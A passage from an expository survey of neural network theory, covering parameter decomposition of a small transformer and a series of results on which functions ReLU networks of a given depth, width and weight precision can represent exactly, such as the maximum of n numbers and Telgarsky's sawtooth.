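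Random masks can miss serious errors. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unimportant each change an output by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. If the masks set their strengths at random, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.3. But removing only the 50 that push the output down raises it by 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversarial search, which uses gradients to find the masks that do the most damage. Their method minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

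| Term | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of g^p over subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that the network needs on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

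The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance term closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. The frequency term discourages a subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. A subcomponent needed on n tokens in a batch adds about n × log2(1 + n) to the penalty. One subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970, and two needed on 500 tokens each add about 8,970 in total, so splitting the jobs between two subcomponents lowers the penalty.

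### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the 28 million weights outside the embedding table, which form 24 matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. Processing a token required 205 of these on average.

The full list of subcomponents is not much shorter than the network. Each one takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 of them take between 15 and 38 million. But the 205 needed for one token take less than 0.8 million numbers, under 3% as many as the weights they came from.

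The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the decomposed model's loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
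| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A small increase in loss can undo a lot of training, so the needed subcomponents leave out much of what the model learned late in training.

The individual subcomponents are fairly easy to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick the odd one out from several pieces of text on which a subcomponent mattered and one on which it did not. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as the units of ordinary transcoders. The rules for single weights failed for nearly all the weights in dense models, so this result supports the methodological version of the relational claim, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

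With the same number of active units, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate one layer's activations. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as parameter decomposition is. But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions in which they were trained, because they had learned to compensate for particular errors. Some that received the original model's activations in training raised the loss by as little as 0.18 under the same conditions, but by about 3 when given the output of other transcoders. The decomposed model's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition.

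Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, where it suggests that a head may be the wrong unit of explanation. It splits the query and key matrices into sums of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, so the product of the two matrices is a sum with one term for each pair of a query and a key subcomponent. Layer 1 of the model has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, giving 720 pairs.

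One pair of query and key subcomponents, active on nearly every token, directs attention to the most recent tokens. Its weights are largest in the head that attends most to the previous token, but it also affects several other heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Another pair combines a query for verbs such as "is" and "seems" with a key for the word "it", and so detects phrases such as "it is". It works mainly through two heads. Someone who studied one head at a time would see only part of each computation.

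Tracing a complete prediction is harder. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that by themselves raise this to 0.895. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. But when the adversarial search varied the other subcomponents active on this prompt, the probability fell below 0.0005. The model also uses subcomponents outside the six to suppress alternatives to "her". A set of 150 subcomponents withstands the search better, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain them all.

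Even the larger version shows only how strongly the subcomponents influence one another on this prompt. It doesn't give the function relating each subcomponent to the others, so nobody could use it to compute the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they have no principled measure of how simple a component is, and that they use the rank and frequency requirements as stand-ins for such a measure.

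### Whether the components are in the network

An optimization designed to find a few simple parts will return some whether or not the network is organized that way. There are several ways to check whether it is.

One test is to give the method more subcomponents than it needs. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half the original number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (They used a stricter definition of "in use" here.) Transcoders used nearly all the units available to them, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. So the number of subcomponents in use seems to depend more on the network than on the number available.

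When the decomposition is repeated from different random starting points, the runs agree far more than chance would predict, but most subcomponents in one run have no close equivalent in another. For each subcomponent in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the closest match in another run and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one matrices, it was 0.28. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81 on the directions they write, depending on the type.

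The components also don't fully meet their own definition. The adversarial search may change only subcomponents that the method has marked as unimportant to some degree, so the output should barely change. But the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the predictions had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues think their method can do better, but they don't want complete robustness. In a network with superposition, every inactive computation adds a little interference, and a sufficiently precise search can always add up the interference that points in one direction, as in the example with 100 subcomponents.

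Editing offers a more practical test, because a part that exists only in the description shouldn't give control over the network's behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues chose what they say was an easy case, a subcomponent that matters on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They left the direction it reads unchanged and made it write the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small low-rank additions to the same matrix. An addition trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but other text more, and one trained on 947 examples disturbed both less.

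Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, made a more demanding edit. Their version of the method decomposes only what the network uses on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder. They applied it to a 12-layer transformer and two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They then took one subcomponent specific to each line and swapped the two subcomponents' output directions, with some rescaling. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The swap worked for both pairs of subcomponents they tried. The subcomponents were not trained to allow such a swap, so its success is better evidence than reconstruction that they correspond to something in the network.

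The same experiment shows how a decomposition can go wrong. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model using only the two lines of Python, the subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them damaged the model's predictions on other text. The activations on two lines of text cover only a small part of the possible directions, which leaves the decomposition unconstrained in the rest.

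With other text included, the results were more consistent. In the four-layer model, two runs from different starting points agreed closely, especially on the directions that subcomponents read. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model for each line separately and compared these decompositions with a joint one. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones, and 32 of these seemed to be used for both lines. However, two short, memorized phrases are an easy case, so agreement on them is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

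The choice of parts still depends partly on the method. A network may have several mechanisms that do the same job, and a method that keeps as few parts as possible may keep one and drop the others. It is also possible to decompose something other than the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related approach that finds directions in weight space by reconstructing the gradients for individual examples. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a trained network may have a range of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. If so, two researchers could divide the same network into different parts, and both could correctly predict what happens when a part is removed.

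## What networks of unlimited width can represent

Parameter decomposition describes one trained network, whereas an architecture's function class is the set of all functions it can compute across every choice of weights. The network b × ReLU(ax) has a small function class, containing only functions that are zero on one side of x = 0 and a straight line from the origin on the other. Adding neurons enlarges the class, so it is largest when the layers can be any width.

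Even then, functions in the class can come as close as one wants to a function outside it. A network approximates a function if its outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of the function's values, and represents it if its outputs equal those values for every real input.

### Approximation with one hidden layer

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) gave a general form of the universal approximation theorem in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. Networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region of inputs to any tolerance, provided that the nonlinear function in each neuron is not a polynomial. The width must be free to grow as the tolerance shrinks.

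The condition on polynomials rules out, for example, a network in which every neuron squares its weighted sum. Its output is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, however many neurons it has, so it can't approximate x³ closely.

ReLU neurons don't have this problem, because each one can add a bend where it is needed. For example, 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) equals x² at 0, 0.5 and 1, and is at most 0.0625 too high in between. With N evenly spaced bends, the largest error between 0 and 1 is 1/(4N²), so ten neurons reduce it to 0.0025 and a hundred to 0.000025. The approximation soon fails outside that range, and at x = 10 the two-neuron network outputs 14.5 instead of 100. No ReLU network stays close to x² for all x, because its outermost pieces are straight lines.

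The theorem rules out any limit on approximation that would hold however many neurons a network has. For example, consider a rating of how much a photograph looks like a cat. Each pixel's brightness lies in a fixed range, so if the rating is a continuous function of the pixels, some network with one hidden layer can compute it to within 0.001 for every possible photograph. That network might need more neurons than anyone could build, but the theorem allows any number. A limit on what these networks can represent therefore needs a further condition, such as a cap on the number of neurons or a requirement that the answers be exact.

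### From piecewise linear functions to the maximum

No ReLU network represents x² exactly, even between 0 and 1. While the same neurons are active, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and a network with h hidden neurons has at most 2^h sets of active neurons. Its function is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of finitely many flat pieces joined without jumps. Arora, Basu and colleagues showed in 2018 that ReLU networks can represent every such function, so with unlimited width and depth they represent exactly the piecewise linear functions. It was still an open question how many hidden layers are needed to represent them all.

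One hidden layer is too few when there are two or more inputs. With two inputs, each ReLU neuron in the first layer makes a fold of constant sharpness along a straight line across the whole plane. A network with one hidden layer adds such folds together, as the exclusive-or network does with its two parallel folds. The function max(0, x1, x2) has three folds, one along the negative half of each axis and one along the diagonal where x1 and x2 are equal and positive. All three stop at (0, 0), but adding folds along complete lines cannot produce a fold that stops. A second hidden layer can fold a surface that the first has already folded, so its folds can bend and end.

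This question reduces to how many hidden layers a network needs to compute a maximum. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise linear function of d inputs can be written by adding and subtracting terms, each of which is the maximum of d + 1 linear functions (constants included). The exclusive-or network is a simple case, since its output depends only on the sum s of the inputs and equals max(0, s) − max(0, 2s − 2). If a network can compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers with k hidden layers, k hidden layers are enough for every piecewise linear function of d inputs, because copies of that network can compute the terms side by side and the output layer can combine them.

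For two numbers, one hidden layer with three neurons is enough:

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| x1 | x2 | ReLU(x1) | ReLU(−x1) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| −4 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The terms ReLU(x1) and −ReLU(−x1) together carry x1 through the layer unchanged, and ReLU(x2 − x1) adds whatever x2 has in excess of it.

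A network can find the largest of n numbers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, and so on until one remains. Given 7, 2, 9 and 4, the first hidden layer picks out 7 and 9, and the second picks out 9. This binary tree needs log2(n) hidden layers, rounded up. For 1,024 numbers, it has ten hidden layers and 3,069 neurons.

### The depth conjecture

In 2021 Hertrich, Basu and colleagues conjectured that no network shallower than the tree could compute the maximum, however wide its layers. If so, the class of functions that networks can represent would keep growing with depth, and each doubling of the number of inputs would require another hidden layer. Several groups proved the conjecture for restricted kinds of network, but nobody found a function that needed more than two hidden layers when the weights could be any numbers.

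Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a network that computes the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers, where the tree needs three. Using this network as a building block, they also built shallower networks for many larger numbers of inputs. Their network for nine inputs has three hidden layers instead of four, but those for six, seven and eight inputs still have three, the same as the tree.

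In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) then used a computer to tackle the problem. Their first hidden layer computes only maxima of pairs, such as max(x1, x2). The second compares two sums of those maxima, and the output layer combines the results. Because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, they averaged each candidate over all orders and checked it only on inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs, the maximum of a pair is the later of the two. All the remaining ReLU terms then have to cancel, leaving only the last input, which gives a finite set of linear equations for the output weights. A solution in exact fractions proves that the network computes the maximum.

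The first version of the paper, from July 2026, reached ten inputs, and a September revision reached twelve. The table shows the largest number of inputs each construction can handle.

| Hidden layers | Binary tree | Bakaev and colleagues | Ruess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently ran a similar search and reached eight inputs. Searching could not settle the general question because the system of equations grew quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs gave 20 equations in 131 unknowns, and eight gave 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns. For nine, they could no longer solve the system exactly.

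In August Wang and Basu still described it as completely open whether any constant number of hidden layers would be enough. Ruess and colleagues conjectured that two would always be enough, but they expected a proof to need new ideas. Within weeks, three papers each proved that two hidden layers can represent every piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs. The papers, by Tallavarjula and Rastegar, by Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, and by Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, appeared within a week of each other in October 2026. Using more than two hidden layers therefore doesn't enlarge the set of functions that networks can represent.

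### Why two hidden layers are enough

The proof by Brunck and colleagues works with shapes instead of networks. A shape's support function measures how far the shape extends in each direction. The triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has the support function max(x1, x2, x3), because each corner contributes one of the three inputs and the function takes the largest. Similarly, the maximum of four numbers is the support function of a tetrahedron. For n numbers, the shape is a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to n corners in n − 1 dimensions.

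Adding two support functions corresponds to sliding one shape along the other. For example, a triangle that slides along a line segment sweeps out a prism. Taking the maximum of two support functions corresponds to forming the smallest convex shape that contains both shapes. One hidden layer can therefore make line segments and the shapes swept out by sliding segments along each other, such as parallelograms and boxes. Two hidden layers can also join a box to a point, which makes a pyramid.

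If we cut a shape in two, its support function is the sum of the two pieces' support functions minus the support function of the face where they meet. The output layer does the adding and subtracting, so cutting requires no extra hidden layers. So the task is to build a simplex from pyramids, some of them counted negatively.

The tetrahedron shows how this works. Take the triangle with corners a, b and c, and slide it along the segment from a to d. The resulting prism divides into the tetrahedron with corners a, b, c and d and a pyramid with a parallelogram as its base. The two meet in the triangle b, c, d. If a, b, c and d now stand for the four inputs, the cut gives this equation:

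max(a, b, c, d) = max(a, b, c) + max(0, d − a) + max(b, c, d) − max(d, max(b, c) + max(0, d − a))

For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the right-hand side is 3 + 3 + 4 − 6 = 4. For 5, 1, 2 and 3, it is 5 + 0 + 3 − 3 = 5. The last term, the pyramid, uses one hidden layer for its inner maxima and another for its outer maximum. All the other terms involve at most three numbers.

The tree already handles four numbers in two hidden layers, so this equation alone gives no new result, but the same kind of argument works for any n with enough pyramids. Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, centre it on zero and divide it according to which coordinates are positive. Exactly n of the regions are copies of the original simplex, and the others come from sliding smaller simplices along each other. For example, a triangle enlarged by a factor of three divides into three copies of itself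 and three parallelograms.

The proof then places n! × 2^(n−2) pyramids over the regions, half counted positively and half negatively. There are 960 pyramids for five inputs and about 929 million for ten. The main step is a counting argument showing that, at almost every point, nearly all the positive and negative pyramids cancel, and the number left over depends only on which region the point is in. Each of the n copies of the simplex has the same count, (n − 1)! up to sign. Translating the shapes back into functions gives n! times the maximum, plus terms that involve maxima of fewer than n numbers. By the same argument for smaller n, networks with two hidden layers can represent those terms, so subtracting them and dividing by n! leaves the maximum.

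Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the exploratory work for this proof. It calculated small cases, spotted patterns in the solutions and proposed the constructions behind the covering and the cancellation. It then translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Brunck and colleagues also give a second proof, which uses homological algebra to build each simplex by filling in its boundary.

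### The price in neurons

Two hidden layers are enough only if they can be very wide. Zimmermann gives an explicit formula for one such network. For N inputs, the first hidden layer has only N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1 neurons, but the width of the second grows faster than exponentially in N.

| Inputs | Zimmermann's two hidden layers | Hidden layers of the binary tree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 and 314 neurons | 6 and 3 neurons |
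| 8 | 37 and 496,868,850 neurons | 12, 6 and 3 neurons |

For eight inputs, removing one hidden layer from the tree increases the number of neurons from 21 to almost 500 million. Zimmermann's proof specifies every weight in the large networks, but its rule for calculating them is too slow to use when N is large.

Networks designed for a particular number of inputs can be much smaller. For six inputs, Zimmermann's formula gives widths of 22 and 315,872. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, needs only 17 and 41. This network places the six inputs at the corners of a hexagon. Its first hidden layer finds the larger of the two inputs on each edge, and of each pair of corners that are two steps apart. The second layer takes 39 absolute values of combinations of these, and

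12 × maximum = 2 × (sum of the six edge maxima) + 21 of the absolute values − the other 18

If one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the edges contribute 4. The three groups of absolute values contribute 8, −4 and 4, so the total is 12, as it should be. A computer search found the equation, but a person can check the proof by hand, because rotating the hexagon moves the largest input to a fixed corner and leaves only a few cases.

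*Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in R^2* (Zanotti, 2025) showed that a network with two hidden layers can represent any function of two inputs with p flat pieces, using a number of neurons proportional to p.

Nobody knows how small a two-layer network that computes the maximum of n numbers can be in general. In *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, Myrisiotis (2026) points out that no known general construction has a total size, including the digits of its weights, that is proven to grow no faster than a power of n. Separate lower bounds apply to networks of limited width.

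### When the weights can't be any number

The new networks depend on fractional weights, because dividing by n! can produce weights that aren't integers. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved in 2023 that the original conjecture is true for integer weights. The binary tree needs only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so with integer weights, K hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers if and only if n is at most 2^K. Two hidden layers therefore cannot compute the maximum of five numbers with integer weights, although Bakaev and colleagues showed that they can with fractions.

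The proof for integer weights depends on whether volumes are odd or even, and areas illustrate the idea in two dimensions. Integer weights produce shapes whose corners have whole-number coordinates, and a parallelogram with such corners has a whole-number area. One hidden layer makes only shapes that divide into such parallelograms, and adding or subtracting them never leaves half a unit of area. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an area of one half, and its support function is max(0, x1, x2), so one hidden layer with integer weights can't compute that function. (By the earlier argument about folds, no other weights would help in this case.) The full proof extends the argument to more dimensions, where fractional weights do help.

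Averkov, Hojny and Merkert generalized the bound in 2025. Write every weight as a fraction in lowest terms, and let q be a prime number that divides none of the denominators. The maximum of n numbers then requires at least log_q(n) hidden layers, rounded up. Biases are exempt and can be any fractions. For two hidden layers, the limit is q² inputs:

| Weights allowed | Smallest prime missing from the denominators | Most inputs the bound permits with two hidden layers |
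|---|---|---|
| Integers | 2 | 4 |
| Binary fractions, such as 3/8 | 3 | 9 |
| Decimal fractions, such as 0.35 | 3 | 9 |
| Denominators that are powers of 30 | 7 | 49 |
| All rational numbers | none | unlimited |

For ten to twelve inputs, the networks that Ruess and colleagues found have no equivalent whose weights have finitely many decimal places. Computers usually store weights as binary fractions, so the same limit applies to the networks people run, even if the rest of the arithmetic is exact.

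In *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, Cheng (2026) constructed a network with two hidden layers and integer weights that computes twice the maximum of six numbers. Halving its output weights gives the maximum, so six inputs need only integer weights in the hidden layers and multiples of one half at the output. For seven inputs, the smallest multiple of the maximum that such an integer-weight network can compute is either two or six times. Networks with two hidden layers whose weights are binary or decimal fractions can compute the maximum of seven numbers if the multiple is two, but not if it is six, because that would require dividing by three. Cheng reduced the question to whether a particular equation has a solution in integers, which is still unknown.

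The bound also gives a minimum precision for the weights of exact networks with two hidden layers. If the network has n inputs, every prime whose square is less than n must divide the denominator of at least one weight. For 1,000 inputs, these are the eleven primes from 2 to 31. Their product is about 200 billion, which takes 38 bits to write down. Brunck and colleagues put the required precision at roughly √n bits, and proved that a number of bits growing as some fixed power of n is enough.

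For fixed q and a fixed number of hidden layers, Myrisiotis turned the bound into a procedure for finding errors. Given any network that is too shallow for the kind of weights it has, the procedure returns an input for which the network gets the maximum wrong. For example, if a network with two hidden layers and integer weights is meant to compute the maximum of five numbers, the procedure returns five numbers for which it fails.

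Other surviving bounds apply to networks that are restricted in how their weights combine instead of in what kind of numbers the weights are. Valerdi proved the original conjecture for input-convex networks, whose weights after the first hidden layer can't be negative, so they can't subtract one pyramid from another. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho proved a weaker bound, proportional to log(log n), for networks whose neurons fold only where two inputs are equal.

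All these limits apply only to exact answers. A network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, and if the inputs are bounded, rounding its weights to enough decimal places changes its output by less than any chosen amount. With decimal weights, such a network can therefore approximate the maximum as closely as desired, but never compute it exactly.

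## Limits on feedforward networks of a given size

Two hidden layers can represent every piecewise linear function, but only if they can be as wide as the function requires. A network with a limited number of neurons or weights can represent fewer functions. Size lower bounds are theorems that any network computing a particular function needs at least a certain number of neurons, weights or layers. What a network of a given size can do can be measured in several ways, and a function that is simple by one measure may still need a large network.

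### Counting flat pieces

The most direct measure is the number of flat pieces in the function. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer has at most as many pieces as its neurons' fold lines cut the plane into. For N neurons and d inputs, the maximum is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of N. Forty neurons and two inputs give at most 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 pieces.

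Deeper networks can have far more. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. For example, one layer can turn (x1, x2) into (|x1|, |x2|), which lays the four quadrants of the plane on top of one another. Any line that the next layer draws then appears in all four quadrants. They proved that a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each, with n at least d, can reach at least

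⌊n/d⌋^(d(k − 1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)]

pieces, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. With two inputs and 40 neurons in four layers of ten, that is 25³ × 56 = 875,000. This network has 371 weights, and the single layer of 40 neurons has only 161. But even a single layer with about 371 weights would have 92 neurons and at most 4,279 pieces.

These counts are maximums, and the weights that reach them may be rare. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the count, so random weights have some chance of reaching it, though the chance may be tiny. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Hanin and Rolnick later bounded the average number of pieces. The network above has 371 adjustable numbers, too few to set the slopes of 875,000 pieces independently, and most of the pieces are folded copies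 of others.

### The sawtooth

Counting pieces gives a lower bound on size if a function really needs many of them. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, found a very simple example, which starts from

f(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5))

As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, making a single tooth. Applying f again to its own output doubles the number of teeth:

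| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f(f(x)) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f(f(f(x))) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As x crosses the first half of the interval, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy of f produces one full tooth. As x crosses the second half, f(x) falls back to 0 and the second copy produces another tooth. With k copies there are 2^(k − 1) teeth, and the network needs only 3k neurons in 2k layers, with the same few weights reused in every copy if desired.

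Widening a layer is much less effective than adding layers. The sum of two piecewise linear functions of x has at most as many pieces as the two have together, but applying one to the output of the other can multiply the number of pieces. Telgarsky used this to prove that a network with one input and l layers (including the output layer) of at most m neurons has at most (2m)^l pieces. Each piece crosses the height 0.5 at most once, so a function with few pieces can't follow a sawtooth with many teeth.

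To turn this into a test, Telgarsky labels 2^k evenly spaced points alternately 0 and 1. The sawtooth network with k copies gets every label right. For k = 43, it has 129 neurons in 86 layers. A two-layer network gets at least a sixth of these points wrong unless it has more than 524,288 neurons in a layer.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result from labelled points to the average error over all inputs. For every k, there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons whose function no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can match to within an average error of 1/64. For k = 20, this means a network with 24,012 neurons computes a function that no 20-layer network with a million neurons can match that closely. Later versions are stronger. In *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), the shallower network needs on the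 order of 2^(k²) neurons instead of 2^k, and there is a continuous family of hard functions instead of one for each k. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the deep network needs a depth of only about k², and the error is at least 1/32.

Unlike many results about exact computation, these bounds also apply to networks that only approximate the function. But the functions are steep, since k copies of f have a slope of 2^k. The output of k copies also depends only on the binary digits of x after the first k − 1, so it is determined by very fine differences between inputs. If a computer stores x to 24 binary places, 25 or more copies return 0 for every input.

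### VC dimension

The fact that a deep network can produce one very complicated pattern of answers doesn't mean it can produce every pattern. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how large a set of inputs can be while the architecture can still produce every pattern of answers on it. Suppose a network answers "yes" when its output is positive and "no" otherwise. Its architecture shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some setting of the weights gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the architecture shatters.

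A perceptron with two inputs shatters three corners of a square, but not all four, because one of the possible labellings is exclusive-or, which it cannot compute. It cannot shatter any other set of four points either, so its VC dimension is 3. The network of Ramsey and colleagues could store all 65,536 patterns of true and false if and only if its architecture shatters the sixteen propositions.

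Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between

c × WL log(W/L) and C × WL log W

where c and C are constants. The two bounds grow at the same rate unless the network has almost as many layers as weights. If every neuron outputs a step instead, as a perceptron does, the VC dimension grows as W log W and depth makes no difference.

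The proof of the lower bound shows how depth helps. Its network could, for example, look up any yes-or-no answer in a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, given the row and column as input. The network stores each row in a single weight, as a binary fraction. In a three-column table, the row "yes, no, yes" would be 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. The first layer picks out the weight for the requested row, and later layers strip off its digits one at a time until they reach the requested column. For the 10,000-by-100 table, the simplest version of the construction has 13,202 weights and 503 layers. It can store any such table, so it shatters a million inputs.

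That comes to about 76 bits per weight, whereas trained transformers stored only about 2 to 4 in the experiments described earlier. Someone who knows the architecture can read 100 answers from a single row weight, so the information is not relational at all. But each row weight must be exact to 100 binary digits. If every weight has 16 bits, 13,202 weights have only 2^211,232 possible settings, so the network can't shatter more than 211,232 inputs.

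A VC dimension guarantees that a network can't produce some labelling of any larger set, but it doesn't identify which. Telgarsky proved in the 2016 paper that if enough points are labelled at random, even the best setting of the weights will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong. For a network with p weights in l layers, enough means on the order of pl² points, times a logarithm. So although the architecture that produces the sawtooth can label an exponentially large set of points in one intricate way, it can't produce most labellings of much smaller sets.

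Another approach counts functions directly. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* restricts the inputs and weights to a bounded range and asks how many functions it takes to have one within ε of every function in the class. For small ε, the number is at most a constant times

(1/ε)^(S − H) / G

where S is the number of weights, H the number of hidden neurons and G the number of ways to reorder neurons within their layers. Each hidden neuron lowers the exponent by one because rescaling it changes nothing. The architecture of the exclusive-or network has S = 9, H = 2 and G = 2, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of distinguishable functions by 128 instead of 512. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves a lower bound of the same form, so no other symmetry could reduce the count much further. However, the count can't tell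 us whether any particular function is in the class.

### Counting paths

Telgarsky's argument requires an input that varies continuously, so that the output can go up and down many times. It therefore doesn't apply when every input is 0 or 1. Krishnan and Mossel found a different argument for binary inputs, based on the path formula, which gives a network's output by multiplying each active path's product by its starting value and adding the results. Every starting value is then 0 or 1, so each output is the sum of some of the path products.

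A network has at most as many independent outputs as it has paths, whatever its weights are. Here, outputs are independent if none can be obtained by multiplying the others by fractions and adding the results. For example, 1, √2 and √3 are independent, but 1, √2 and 3 + 5√2 are not. A network of width w and depth d has on the order of w^d paths if it has at most w inputs.

Krishnan and Mossel then chose a function whose outputs are all independent. It assigns a prime number to each of its n inputs and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose inputs are 1. With three inputs and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the eight possible outputs are

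1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15, √30

A 1940 theorem of Besicovitch implies that the outputs are independent for any number of primes. Any network that computes the function exactly must therefore have w^d at least on the order of 2^n.

For n = 100, 2^n is about 10^30. Ignoring constants, a network of depth 10 needs a width of about 1,000, and a network of depth 2 needs about 10^15. The depth-2 figure is far too low, because the general formula allows for as many inputs as neurons in a layer. With 100 inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden neuron lies on only 101 paths, including one from its bias, so the network needs at least 10^28 neurons. One neuron for each of the 2^100 possible inputs would be enough to compute any function, so a network with one hidden layer can do little better than store the answer for each input.

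A deep network can multiply by one square root at a time. If a is the product so far, x the next input and p its prime, two neurons compute

ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(√p × a − M(1 − x))

where M is larger than any value the product can reach. When x is 0, the second term vanishes and the result is a. When x is 1, the first term vanishes and the result is √p × a. This takes n + 1 layers with two neurons each, if every layer can read its own input directly. (Otherwise, extra neurons have to carry the unused inputs forward.) With a few hundred weights, a network of depth 101 produces 2^100 independent outputs, because its path products combine the same weights in exponentially many ways.

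The lower bound holds only if the outputs are exact real numbers. A network can approximate a product of square roots by adding their logarithms, which takes a single weighted sum, and then approximating the exponential of the total. For 2 and 5, the logarithms of the square roots are 0.3466 and 0.8047. They add up to 1.1513, whose exponential is 3.162, or √10 to three decimal places. Krishnan and Mossel note that fixed-depth circuits of gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold can compute the first N binary digits of the product with a number of gates polynomial in n and N. ReLU networks can imitate these circuits, so the lower bound fails even for extremely accurate approximations. Proving a similar bound for networks with yes-or-no outputs and weights of limited precision would solve a long-standing problem in circuit complexity.

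### The width needed for a maximum

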